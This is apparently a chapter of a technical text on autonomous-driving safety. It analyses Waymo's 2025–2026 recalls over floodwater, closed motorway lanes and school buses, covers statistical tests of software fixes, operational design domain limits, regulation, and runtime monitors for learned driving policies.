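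Waymo discloses little about the learned parts of its system in its reports on three recalls from December 2025 to July 2026. In each report, it lists the entire automated driving system as the faulty component and leaves the cause field blank. Only the school-bus report gives more detail, linking the fault to a change in how the software predicts what other road users intend. Developers often use learned models for this task, but Waymo does not say whether its predictor is learned, or whether engineers changed a model, its training data or a written rule.

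It still helps to divide each incident into detection (whether the system registered the object or signal), interpretation (what it took that object or signal to mean for driving) and response (what the car then did). These stages describe the system's behaviour and may not correspond to separate parts of a learned policy.

Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it carried out these recalls by updating the software or restricting where and when the cars drive, without bringing any car into a garage.

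### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Government Technology reports that Waymo later took most of a day to retrieve the car by way of a trail along Salado Creek. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

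The car detected the water well enough to slow down, but the system registered only that the water might be impassable. The clearest failure was the response, because the car drove into water it had not established as safe. Waymo describes the defect as limited to "higher speed roadways" and does not explain why. The software may have weighed the danger of entering the water against the risk of being hit from behind if the car stopped in a fast lane.

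An engineer could have found this error without simulating water, by giving the planner a lane already marked as possibly impassable, varying the speed limit and the traffic behind, and checking whether the car stops in time. Tests on slow streets alone might have missed the problem. Engineers would need to test separately, on a track, whether the sensors can distinguish a deep flood from a wet road, because the surface of the water does not reveal its depth. Waymo also had real cases to work from. Its cars had already got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix with passengers on board, including during a storm the previous September, according to Government Technology.

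On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This made O smaller and left G unchanged, since the report describes no change in how a car responds to water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy on 11 May, when NHTSA told the company in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to file an amended report describing that remedy.

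The interim limits failed to keep cars out of floodwater in Atlanta on 20 May. More than two inches of rain fell there during the afternoon rush hour. The local newspaper, AJC (2026), reports that one car needed recovery and that a "handful" of others were briefly stuck. Waymo told AJC that the roads had flooded before the National Weather Service sent a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts are only one of its inputs. A limit based on weather can't keep cars out of floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer AJC's question about those.

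Waymo said that a car in the Atlanta incident "encountered a flooded road and stopped" (Quartz, 2026). This could mean that the car stopped safely at the water's edge or that it stopped in the flood. An investigator would need to know how far the car was from the water to tell whether the response had improved. One passenger told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over into a flooded church car park, so a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe took it into the water.

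Waymo then suspended service in several cities. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called a pause responsible but said that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather.

### Closed motorway lanes

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing motorway ramps and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking an adjacent lane as closed and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall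 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo writes that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. Either the system did not detect the signs, or it detected them but did not interpret them as closing the ramp.

Waymo attributes the Bay Area failures to software that put too much weight on avoiding other motorway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that recognised the zone but entered it to avoid something else would have responded wrongly, while one that treated the cones as separate obstacles with a usable gap between them would have misinterpreted the scene. The seven cars may not all have failed for the same reason.

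Engineers with access to the logs could separate these explanations by replaying each event with the lanes correctly marked as closed. If the car still entered, the problem would be in how it set priorities; otherwise, it would be that the car had failed to recognise the closure on the road.

The two causes also call for different tests beforehand. To test recognition, a tester can run pairs of routes that differ only in whether the ramp is open, as Fail2Drive does with its obstacles. To test priorities, the tester has to combine a closure with another hazard, such as debris or a slow lorry in the open lane. Pairwise combinatorial testing would include this case.

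The outcome resembles PlanT 2.0's, which drove toward roadworks once the cones were gone, but Waymo's cars passed cones that were still in place. The filing does not show that a shortcut was responsible.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed motorway driving on 25 June. By 29 June, every driverless car had the update. It improves how the car recognises construction zones and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car whenever it detects that the car may be in one, which reduces the danger even if the car recognises the zone late. Waymo also enabled more help from remote staff. The report contains no test results for any of these changes.

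Events clustered on 19 April and 18 May, probably because cars in a fleet share their software. After one human driver misreads a closure, the next may still read it correctly, but robotaxis with the same software are likely to repeat an error at the same closure until the company intervenes.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus. They must stay stopped until the signals end.

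On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

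Waymo explained the fault in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from blocking school buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes registered that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on to get out of the way.

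In these cases the car detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it, but then changed its interpretation while waiting and acted on the new one. The features for priority vehicles had existed before the August release without causing this behaviour, so comparing the old and new releases on recorded encounters with stopped school buses could have caught the error. A four-second roll-out would usually have missed it, because the car responds correctly at first. The test has to run in closed loop until the bus retracts its stop arm. The new prediction method may have scored well on its own tests.

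Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that stops its software from putting the priority features ahead of waiting for a school bus. On 20 November, the Austin school district sent the company a complaint, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The district had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said that updates were in place. In one of them, the car drove on while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo rolled out the update gradually, so some of those five cars may not have had it yet.

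The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours. Waymo refused and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January 2026, the district's count of illegal passes had reached 24.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one January incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear morning in Austin, an empty Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed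 the bus during the same stop, and there were no crashes.

The car was right to stop and request help when it detected something it could not interpret with confidence. The error was in the remote assistant's answer. Waymo's November update would not have prevented this failure, because it changed how the software ranked waiting against blocking another vehicle. A better test would have included the remote assistant, with the same video quality and time pressure as in real operation, and checked whether one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

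Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's school transport, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that some Waymo cars did not stop for the bus at all. If so, illegal passes had at least three causes, and an update could remove one cause while the total number of passes kept rising.

### Did the November update work?

NHTSA closed its investigation on 6 November 2026 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the update.

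Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). In mid-November the query was still open, and NHTSA had not determined whether the update was adequate.

The later incidents show that the update did not end illegal passes, but it may still have made them less frequent. Most cars had the faulty release for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before NHTSA opened the query. At an unchanged weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would fall in the later period. If just over half did, the rate could have fallen by nearly three-quarters. However, if NHTSA stopped collecting incidents long before it opened the query, a majority in the later period would mean little or no improvement.

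Austin's early figures are also inconclusive. Excluding holidays, about five school weeks passed between the district's letter and mid-January. At 1.5 violations a week, seven or eight would be expected in that time, and the district's total rose by five. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a one in four chance of five or fewer violations.

Waymo's statement would be better evidence of an improvement if citations were a consistent measure of violations. Its recall report lists 12 citations in the seven weeks to 14 November 2025, or 1.7 a week. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. With no citations in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15 a week, about 90% below the earlier rate. But a citation depends on somebody recording the offence and deciding to issue one, and Waymo is the only source for the claim.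 Waymo also probably changed its software more than once in that time, so a later update may have caused the improvement. NHTSA and Waymo can both be right if illegal passes continued through the winter and became rare in the spring.

### How to check a repair

1. **Reproduce the failure with the old software.** If the old version passes the simulated incident, the simulation lacks something that mattered on the road, and a pass by the new version has no value. For the recalled school-bus fault, the simulation needs the full length of the stop and the surrounding traffic.
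2. **Run the new version in the same scene.** Inspect the plan and the detections as well as the outcome, because the car may have stayed still for an unrelated reason.
3. **Vary the scene.** The Atlanta car came from a side street and the Austin car from the opposite direction, so both belong in the test set. Others might vary the number of lanes, low sun on the warning lights, other drivers passing the bus and a wrong answer from remote assistance.
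4. **Test for regressions.** Run the new version through the situations that the old behaviour was meant to handle. Waymo's cars give way to priority vehicles for good reason, and a car that never moves near a school bus could block an ambulance. Rerun the general test set as well.
5. **Decide in advance how many road encounters to count, then count every failure.** A tester who stops after the first long clean run can mistake luck for improvement.

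In early December 2025, Waymo tested two cars for four hours in a car park, using seven school buses of different makes provided by the Austin school district. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed the test. Even if the cars had made 100 approaches without a violation, a system that illegally passes one bus in 50 would have a 13% chance of the same result. A car park also lacks most of the traffic in which a car might detect that it is blocking someone.

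FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo also said it had collected data with the district on light patterns and conditions. Such data can improve signal detection, which may have been the problem in the January incident. They are less relevant to the fault in the recall, where the car had already responded to the bus.

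### How many clean encounters are enough?

Let p be the old failure rate per encounter, and suppose the company wants to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is below a fraction f of p. By the rule of three, it needs about 3/(f·p) encounters without a failure. The 3 becomes 4.7 if there is one failure and 6.3 if there are two. The table uses the invented rate from the earlier school-bus example, one illegal pass in 50 encounters.

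| Claim about the new rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than before | 150 | 237 | 315 |
| Less than half the old rate | 300 | 474 | 630 |
| At least 90% lower | 1,500 | 2,370 | 3,150 |

An update that cuts the failure rate from 2% to 0.5% has only a 47% chance of meeting the smallest target, 150 encounters without a failure. Requiring a perfect record would therefore mean rejecting this update more often than not. It is better to plan for more encounters and allow a few failures.

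At that example's rate of 50 encounters per million miles, a fleet would have to drive three million miles to have 150 encounters and 30 million to have 1,500. At two million miles a week, that would take a week and a half for the weakest claim and 15 weeks for the strongest.

If the number of encounters is unknown, an evaluator can count weeks instead, as long as exposure stays about the same. Starting from Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without a violation are enough to show some improvement, and 20 are needed to show a 90% fall, not counting summer holidays. Both measures are approximate because the old rate is itself an estimate. With 19 recorded violations in about 13 weeks, the true average could plausibly have been between 0.9 and 2.3 a week.

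The formula also treats encounters as independent. If 100 cars pass the same closed ramp correctly on one night, they provide good evidence about that ramp but much less about others. A company should therefore count different sites and layouts for construction zones, and include school bus encounters from different routes, bus designs, light conditions and cities.

### What incident counts leave out

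A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but they may not have to report a car that drives past a school bus or into a construction zone without hitting anything. One investigation began after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The Atlanta bus incident involved no crash, and NHTSA opened that investigation because of a news story.

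The number of recorded violations also depends on whether school buses have cameras. School Transportation News reports that Austin has had them on all 519 of its buses since 2024. A district without them could have just as many violations and record almost none, so Austin's high count does not show that the cars drive worse there.

The published school-bus figures differ partly because each organisation counts something else.

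| Source | What it counts | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations linked to the recalled fault | 12 | 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin school district | Illegal passes | 19 | Start of school year to 20 November 2025 |
| Austin school district | Illegal passes | 24 | Start of school year to mid-January 2026 |
| Atlanta public schools | Illegal passes | 6 | Not stated |
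| NHTSA's recall query | Citations from the Austin district | 8 | Not stated |

Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA has marked the total in its recall query as confidential. At most ten of Austin's 24 violations came after 5 November, so the majority that NHTSA describes must include later incidents, incidents in other cities or incidents missing from the district's count.

Companies also write the chronologies in their own recall reports. In its report on the school-bus recall, Waymo says that its engineers found the fault in October and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. The report omits the Austin district's letter and a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), in which NHTSA asked whether the company planned a recall. Waymo also dates the first known event to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident, but it describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, whereas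 NHTSA describes one that stopped. The filings alone don't show whether these are the same event.

The most important missing figure is the number of encounters, without which outsiders can't convert a count of violations into a failure rate. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, which would help to distinguish failures of detection, interpretation and response.

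The counts don't allow a fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers either, because they don't include how often Waymo's cars encountered stopped buses. The Austin district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 190 per school week. Waymo's 1.5 a week was 0.8% of that total. Its cars passed illegally more often per encounter than the average driver if they accounted for less than 0.8% of all encounters with stopped buses, and less often if they accounted for more.

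## Drawing the deployment boundary

When a policy fails in some condition, the company can repair the policy or keep the car out of that condition. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo started with the second option, keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. Before a release, a company has to make this choice for every condition it has tested and decide what to do about those it hasn't. The company's written ODD records these decisions.

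### From test results to a written limit

A company can turn evidence into a boundary in five steps:

1. Choose attributes that the car or its operator can measure, such as rain in millimetres per hour.
2. Fix a driving standard, test at increasingly difficult values, and take the last value at which the policy met the standard.
3. Test the attributes in combination.
4. Subtract a margin for measurement error and for conditions that worsen during a trip.
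5. State what the car does at the limit.

The margin follows from a short calculation. Let L be the worst value that the tests support, e the fraction by which the true value can exceed the reading, r the fastest likely increase per minute, and t the number of minutes the car needs to get off the road. The written limit W must then satisfy

(1 + e)·W + r·t ≤ L, or W ≤ (L − r·t)/(1 + e).

The imaginary robotaxi is allowed to drive in measured rain of up to 7 mm per hour. Suppose the true rate can be 20% above the reading and can rise by 0.5 mm per hour each minute during the three minutes the car needs to park. The tests then have to cover rain of up to 1.2 × 7 + 3 × 0.5 = 9.9 mm per hour.

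Separate limits on conditions such as speed and rain allow every combination within them, so the car has to pass in the worst combination. The robotaxi fails at 50 km/h on a rainy night. Its owner could lower the speed limit everywhere or only for rainy nights. Lowering it only for rainy nights loses fewer trips, but the car then has to determine correctly which limit applies.

For dangers with no measurable attribute, such as the hanging beam, the company has to rely on the policy, a runtime monitor or a supervising driver.

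### A noise limit for each manoeuvre

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) propose a way to derive ODD limits from tests. Both work for NVIDIA and tested the company's own Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters. The model plans a 64-point path over the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead".

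They ran the model on 1,996 real driving clips with clean images and then with eight perturbations: four levels of random pixel noise, a darker and a brighter image, and two densities of synthetic fog. This gave 15,968 pairs of clip and perturbation. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the random change in pixel brightness. According to Priyadershi and Frtunikj's companion paper *Lost in Fog* (2026), a σ of 10 is typical of a camera sensor, and 70 represents severe noise in low light.

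The noise limit was the highest tested σ at which the mean path error stayed below 1.15 times its value with clean images. Across all clips, the error was 2.00 m with clean images, 2.16 m at σ = 50 and 2.30 m at σ = 70, so the overall limit was 50. The calculation was then repeated for seven manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Error with clean images (m) | Noise limit (σ) | 95% interval | High-severity share (%) |
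|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving slightly right | 7 | 1.94 | 30 | 30–70 | 13.6 |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3 |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8 |
| Stop signals | 302 | 2.47 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8 |
| Intersections | 344 | 2.12 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8 |

Four manoeuvres reached 70, the highest level tested, so their true limits may be higher. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit of 50 is stricter than necessary for these four. They suggest that tolerance depends more on how precisely the car has to steer or judge distance than on how complex the scene is. A traffic light stands out even in a noisy image, unlike a faint lane edge. The clearest example, moving slightly right to get round something, has only seven clips.

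### How bad a failure is

The last column of the table measures severity. For each pair, the researchers calculated the distance between the model's plans with clean and perturbed images. They fitted a mixture of overlapping bell curves to the distances for the 5,443 pairs in which the written explanation had also changed. Six curves fitted best, and the researchers treat these as six severity bands.

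The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared offsets at all 64 points of the path. Dividing it by √64, or 8, gives a typical offset per point.

| Band | Mean distance between plans (m) | Typical offset per point (m) | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 35 |
| C1 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 31 |
| C2 | 29.4 | 3.7 | 17 |
| C3 | 47.2 | 5.9 | 11 |
| C4 | 76.0 | 9.5 | 4 |
| C5 | 124.2 | 15.5 | 1 |

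The high-severity share is the percentage of cases in C4 and C5. It was 11.8% for stop signals and 2.9% for lane keeping, although stop signals had the higher noise limit. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose that the ODD list two numbers for each manoeuvre, the noise level at which failure starts and how often a failure is severe. They would accept a manoeuvre only if both numbers met their targets, and they leave the severity target to whoever decides how much risk is tolerable.

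Similar averages can hide differences in severity. Among cases with a changed explanation, the plan moved by a mean of 23.3 m under the strongest noise and 21.0 m with brighter images. However, 7.5% of the noise cases were in the highest two bands, compared with 4.9% of the brightness cases.

### Do these limits hold up?

The manoeuvres could all share one noise limit, because every 95% interval in the table includes both 50 and 70. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the clips at random, the limit for stop signals was 70 in only 56% of the draws. The limit for right turns was 70 in 97.5% of the draws, but there were only 40 right-turn clips, and the model's error in them fell as noise rose. The paper attributes that fall to the small sample.

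The overall limit of 50 is also fragile. For the 1,558 clips in the seven manoeuvres, the mean error at σ = 70 was 2.214 m and the permitted error was 2.209 m. If the mean error had been 5 millimetres smaller, the limit would have been 70.

A percentage rule allows more added error where the model was already less accurate. Stop signals had a clean error of 2.47 m, so the rule allowed another 0.37 m. Following a vehicle had a clean error of 1.75 m, which allowed another 0.26 m. *Lost in Fog* reports that perturbations added up to 0.36 m for stop signals and 0.34 m for following. Stop signals therefore lost slightly more accuracy in metres but received the higher limit. With a fixed allowance of 0.30 m for every manoeuvre, neither would have passed all the tests.

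All the tests were open-loop, and nobody counted collisions. The model needed 8 to 15 seconds to produce each plan on a data-centre processor, so a version fast enough to drive a car would need its own tests.

Pixel noise is a poor substitute for weather. The researchers did not test rain. They added noise independently to each frame, whereas a raindrop on the lens blurs the same patch for many frames. An operator also can't look up σ in a weather forecast, although a car might estimate it from its images.

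Fog is closer to a usable ODD attribute because the study relates it to visibility. In the denser fog, where visibility was about 100 m, the mean path error rose by only 4.5%. The 15% rule would therefore allow the model to drive in it at any speed, even though a car travelling at 100 km/h on a wet road needs about 100 m to stop. Few clips are likely to contain an obstacle just beyond the visible distance, so the mean error is a poor measure of the main danger in fog.

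The severity shares are subject to selection bias because they cover only cases in which the explanation changed. According to the figures in *Lost in Fog*, about 35% of the plans that moved by more than 5 m kept the same explanation. Dividing the severe cases by all tests of each manoeuvre gives rates of at least 2.9% for stop signals, 3.1% for intersections and 0.8% for lane keeping. The rate for stop signals is still almost four times that for lane keeping, but it is no longer higher than the rate for intersections.

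The shares also pool all eight perturbations, so they do not give the severity of failures just beyond the noise limit. The distance between two plans is a weak measure of danger. If the model plans to stop where it had planned to drive on, the distance is large whether stopping is cautious or reckless. A plan that runs 3.5 m to the side throughout, perhaps in the oncoming lane, has a distance of 28 m, so the study would put it in C2 and not count it as severe.

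The six bands may not be real categories either. Describing a smooth distribution with a long tail can also take several bell curves, and the bands' growing distances and shrinking shares fit that pattern. The researchers call the bands an observational summary.

The published values of σ should not go into an ODD, but the two-part entry is still a good idea, because a company should know what happens when a car exceeds a limit. To use it, engineers would need closed-loop tests in measurable conditions, with severity expressed as impact speed or time spent in the wrong lane.

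### Starting narrow or starting broad

Waymo began with small areas and has widened them. Tesla lets customers use its supervised system across a wide range of roads and weather.

A narrow boundary makes testing easier. Allowing two values instead of three for each of ten attributes reduces the number of combinations from 59,049 to 1,024. The company can measure failure rates in the conditions that remain and adjust the boundary quickly when a fault appears. These advantages matter most when nobody in the car can take over. But passengers lose service whenever conditions fall outside the boundary, as they did when Waymo suspended service in several cities because of flooding. The driverless fleet also collects no data on the conditions it avoids.

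A broad boundary exposes the policy to far more variety, including events that no engineer anticipated. The supervising driver is a flexible safeguard, because a person can recognise a hanging beam without having trained on one. Customers also get help with driving on roads that a driverless service might not reach for years.

A better policy does not automatically make a supervised car safer, because drivers may pay less attention when they rarely have to act. As a hypothetical example, suppose a policy makes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of them, which leaves one uncaught error per 100,000 miles. If an update reduces the errors to one per 10,000 miles but drivers then catch only 90%, the rate of uncaught errors stays the same.

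The law also treats supervised and automated driving differently. Under a UN rule on driver assistance, published in EUR-Lex, such systems "support – but do not replace – a driver". Only an automated driving system has to manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD. A broad ODD for a supervised product therefore does not mean that the policy can drive alone there.

The narrow approach is better supported for driverless operation because the company must show good performance before removing the human driver. To gather evidence for widening the boundary, the company can still send cars with trained drivers just outside it and turn what they encounter into test scenarios. It can then extend one limit at a time. It should repeat the combination tests with each extension, since a higher rain limit also permits heavier rain at night.

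Narrowing the deployment boundary should require less evidence than widening it. One confirmed failure can justify a temporary restriction across the fleet if other vehicles plausibly share its cause, but a few trips in heavy rain without a failure are not enough to justify a higher limit.

### Who sets the boundary

The manufacturer usually writes the ODD. Legal systems differ in whether a public authority examines it before the cars drive.

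The US federal government does not approve car models before sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes mainly after deployment, through enforcement and defect investigations, as Consumer Reports (2026) explains in comments to the agency. NHTSA is working on requirements for how automated cars behave, with objective tests of "behavioral competencies". Its head, Jonathan Morrison, aims to complete them before President Trump's current term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency is also revising its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists roadworks, remote assistance and safety cases among the possible chapters.

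Under rules it introduced in 2018, California requires manufacturers to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles before deployment. The application must state the ODD, and the manufacturer must certify that the car cannot drive itself outside it. Level 2 driver-assistance products do not need these permits.

The EU requires approval of the vehicle type. Under its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer submits an information document based on a set template, according to the European Commission. In a draft of that template, the European Commission (2021) asked for the ODD and for the countries and areas where the manufacturer had assessed the system against local traffic rules. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* by Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) contains the EU's guidance on testing and the ODD.

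The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global framework for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The framework has two parts, neither of which covers driver assistance. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A parallel global technical regulation also covers countries with other systems, including the United States and China.

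Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027 at the earliest. The parallel global technical regulation does not automatically change national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin incorporating it, but can give notice that it cannot.

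The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and monitoring after release than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a requirement that the chosen scenarios "provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries". The manufacturer must also explain the metrics and targets it used to judge that coverage. Foretellix sells software for this purpose. Its statement that miles driven are not evidence is too strong, since the rules it quotes include real-world testing alongside simulation and track testing.

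China is preparing more detailed mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 based on the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In June 2026, the standard had been drafted and was going through approval, according to the German-language report *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). The standard includes standardised test scenarios.

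Fixed tests give every manufacturer the same target, but they sample only a few points within an ODD. A safety case can address the whole ODD, but its value depends on competent people challenging it. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, US safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also asks that incident reports state whether the system was outside its ODD, which would help outsiders judge whether the boundary was in the wrong place or the car failed to stay within it.

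### A boundary entry for rain on fast roads

Suppose the imaginary robotaxi's owner wants to add divided roads with a speed limit of 90 km/h. Its engineers start with one hazard, a stationary car in the lane, and measure the distance at which the policy confirms it. They run 300 tests in each condition, mostly in simulation with some checks on a track, and keep the shortest distance for each condition. All the values are invented.

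The robotaxi must stop at least 15 m short of the stationary car. With a delay of 0.8 seconds and braking at 5 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 41 m to stop from 60 km/h, 53 m from 70, 67 m from 80 and 83 m from 90.

| Rain (mm per hour) | Detection by day (m) | Highest speed by day (km/h) | Detection at night (m) | Highest speed at night (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 4 | 110 | 90 | 75 | 70 |
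| 6 | 95 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 8 | 80 | 70 | 45 | Below 50 |

The company decides to rely on the results up to 6 mm per hour. Exits are at most 3 km apart, so a car at 60 km/h reaches the next one within three minutes. With the same measurement error and rate of increase as in the city, the written limit is (6 − 1.5)/1.2 = 3.75 mm per hour, which the company rounds down to 3.5.

At night, the robotaxi would have to drive at 60 km/h among traffic moving at 90, and another car might hit it from behind. The company therefore excludes night trips that begin on a wet road until it has tested that risk. A wet road counts as rain even after a shower ends, because lorries still throw up spray that a rain gauge does not measure.

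Engineers also calculate what happens if a cloudburst brings 8 mm of rain per hour before the car can reach the exit. By day, braking from 80 km/h, it still stops 13 m short of the stationary car. At night, it stops 4 m short when braking from 60 km/h, but from 80 km/h it hits the stationary car at 54 km/h. At night, therefore, slowing down immediately matters more than reaching the exit quickly.

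| Part of the entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped divided roads with limits up to 90 km/h and exits no more than 3 km apart |
| Starting by day | Measured rain no higher than 3.5 mm per hour and no reported flooding |
| Starting at night | Dry road and no rain forecast for the trip |
| Speed in rain or on a wet road | At most 80 km/h by day and 60 km/h at night |
| If rain exceeds the daytime limit | Slow to 70 km/h, leave at the next exit and park |
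| If rain begins at night | Slow to 60 km/h at once, leave at the next exit and park |
| Severity just beyond the limit | At 8 mm per hour, a night-time collision at 54 km/h if the car fails to slow from 80 |
| Validity | The tested software release, sensors and tyres |
| Evidence needed to allow rain at night | Closed-loop tests with faster traffic approaching from behind, then supervised trips |

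A tyre or a ladder on the road is smaller than a stationary car, so the policy would probably detect it later. The engineers have to repeat the calculation for such objects and use the lowest resulting speed before the company adopts the entry.

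## Detecting the limit while driving and responding in time

The boundary entry for rain requires the imaginary robotaxi to slow down and leave the road when measured rain exceeds 3.5 mm per hour. This works only if the car detects the rain early enough and has somewhere to stop. For a danger the ODD does not list, such as the hanging beam, the car needs some other sign that its policy may be about to fail.

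A warning from a runtime monitor helps only if it comes while the car or the driver can still avoid the danger. False warnings also have to be rare enough that people keep responding to the real ones.

### Kinds of runtime monitor

| Monitor | Signal | Reason for an alarm | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD check | Map position, weather, light, sensor health | A value passes a written limit | Dangers the ODD does not list; late data |
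| Novelty detector | Camera images or the policy's internal signals | The input is unlike the training data | Familiar scenes that the policy handles badly |
| Uncertainty or disagreement | Differences between candidate plans or between models | The differences exceed a threshold | Errors that all the plans or models share |
| Learned failure predictor | Internal signals, the car's state or the plan | The input resembles earlier failures | Kinds of failure missing from its training |
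| Path check | The planned path and the detected objects | The path breaks a safety rule | Objects the system did not detect |

An ODD check lets an engineer trace every alarm to a written limit, and it lets the car end a trip before anything goes wrong. But the data may come too late, as Waymo says the flood advisory did in Atlanta. A camera can also be clean and working but record very little because it faces a low sun.

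Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, built a novelty detector by compressing a model's internal signals and fitting a mixture of bell curves to the signals from the training data. The detector scores each new input by −log p(x), where p(x) is the input's probability density under that mixture. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a version that records which patterns of neurons are active during training and raises an alarm when an unknown pattern occurs. Both versions detect unfamiliarity rather than danger, so they may flag a harmless mural because it is unfamiliar and miss a cyclist at risk on the inside because the scene resembles the training data.

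Checking for disagreement between models has a different weakness, since it misses errors that all the models make. Several planners trained on PlanT 2.0's data might all rely on cones, as PlanT 2.0 does, and all plan to drive toward a warning sign with no cones around it.

A learned failure predictor trains on examples of the policy failing. Torfah, Xie and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to the ODD itself in *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*. Their monitor treats the driving system as a black box and uses only quantities that the car can observe while driving. Software simulates many situations, labels each run by whether the system met its safety requirement, and trains the monitor to predict violations. The software then looks for cases that the monitor gets wrong, adds them to the training data and repeats the process. The trained monitor approximates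 G, the region of good performance. It can't cover dangers that the simulator doesn't model or that the chosen quantities don't reflect.

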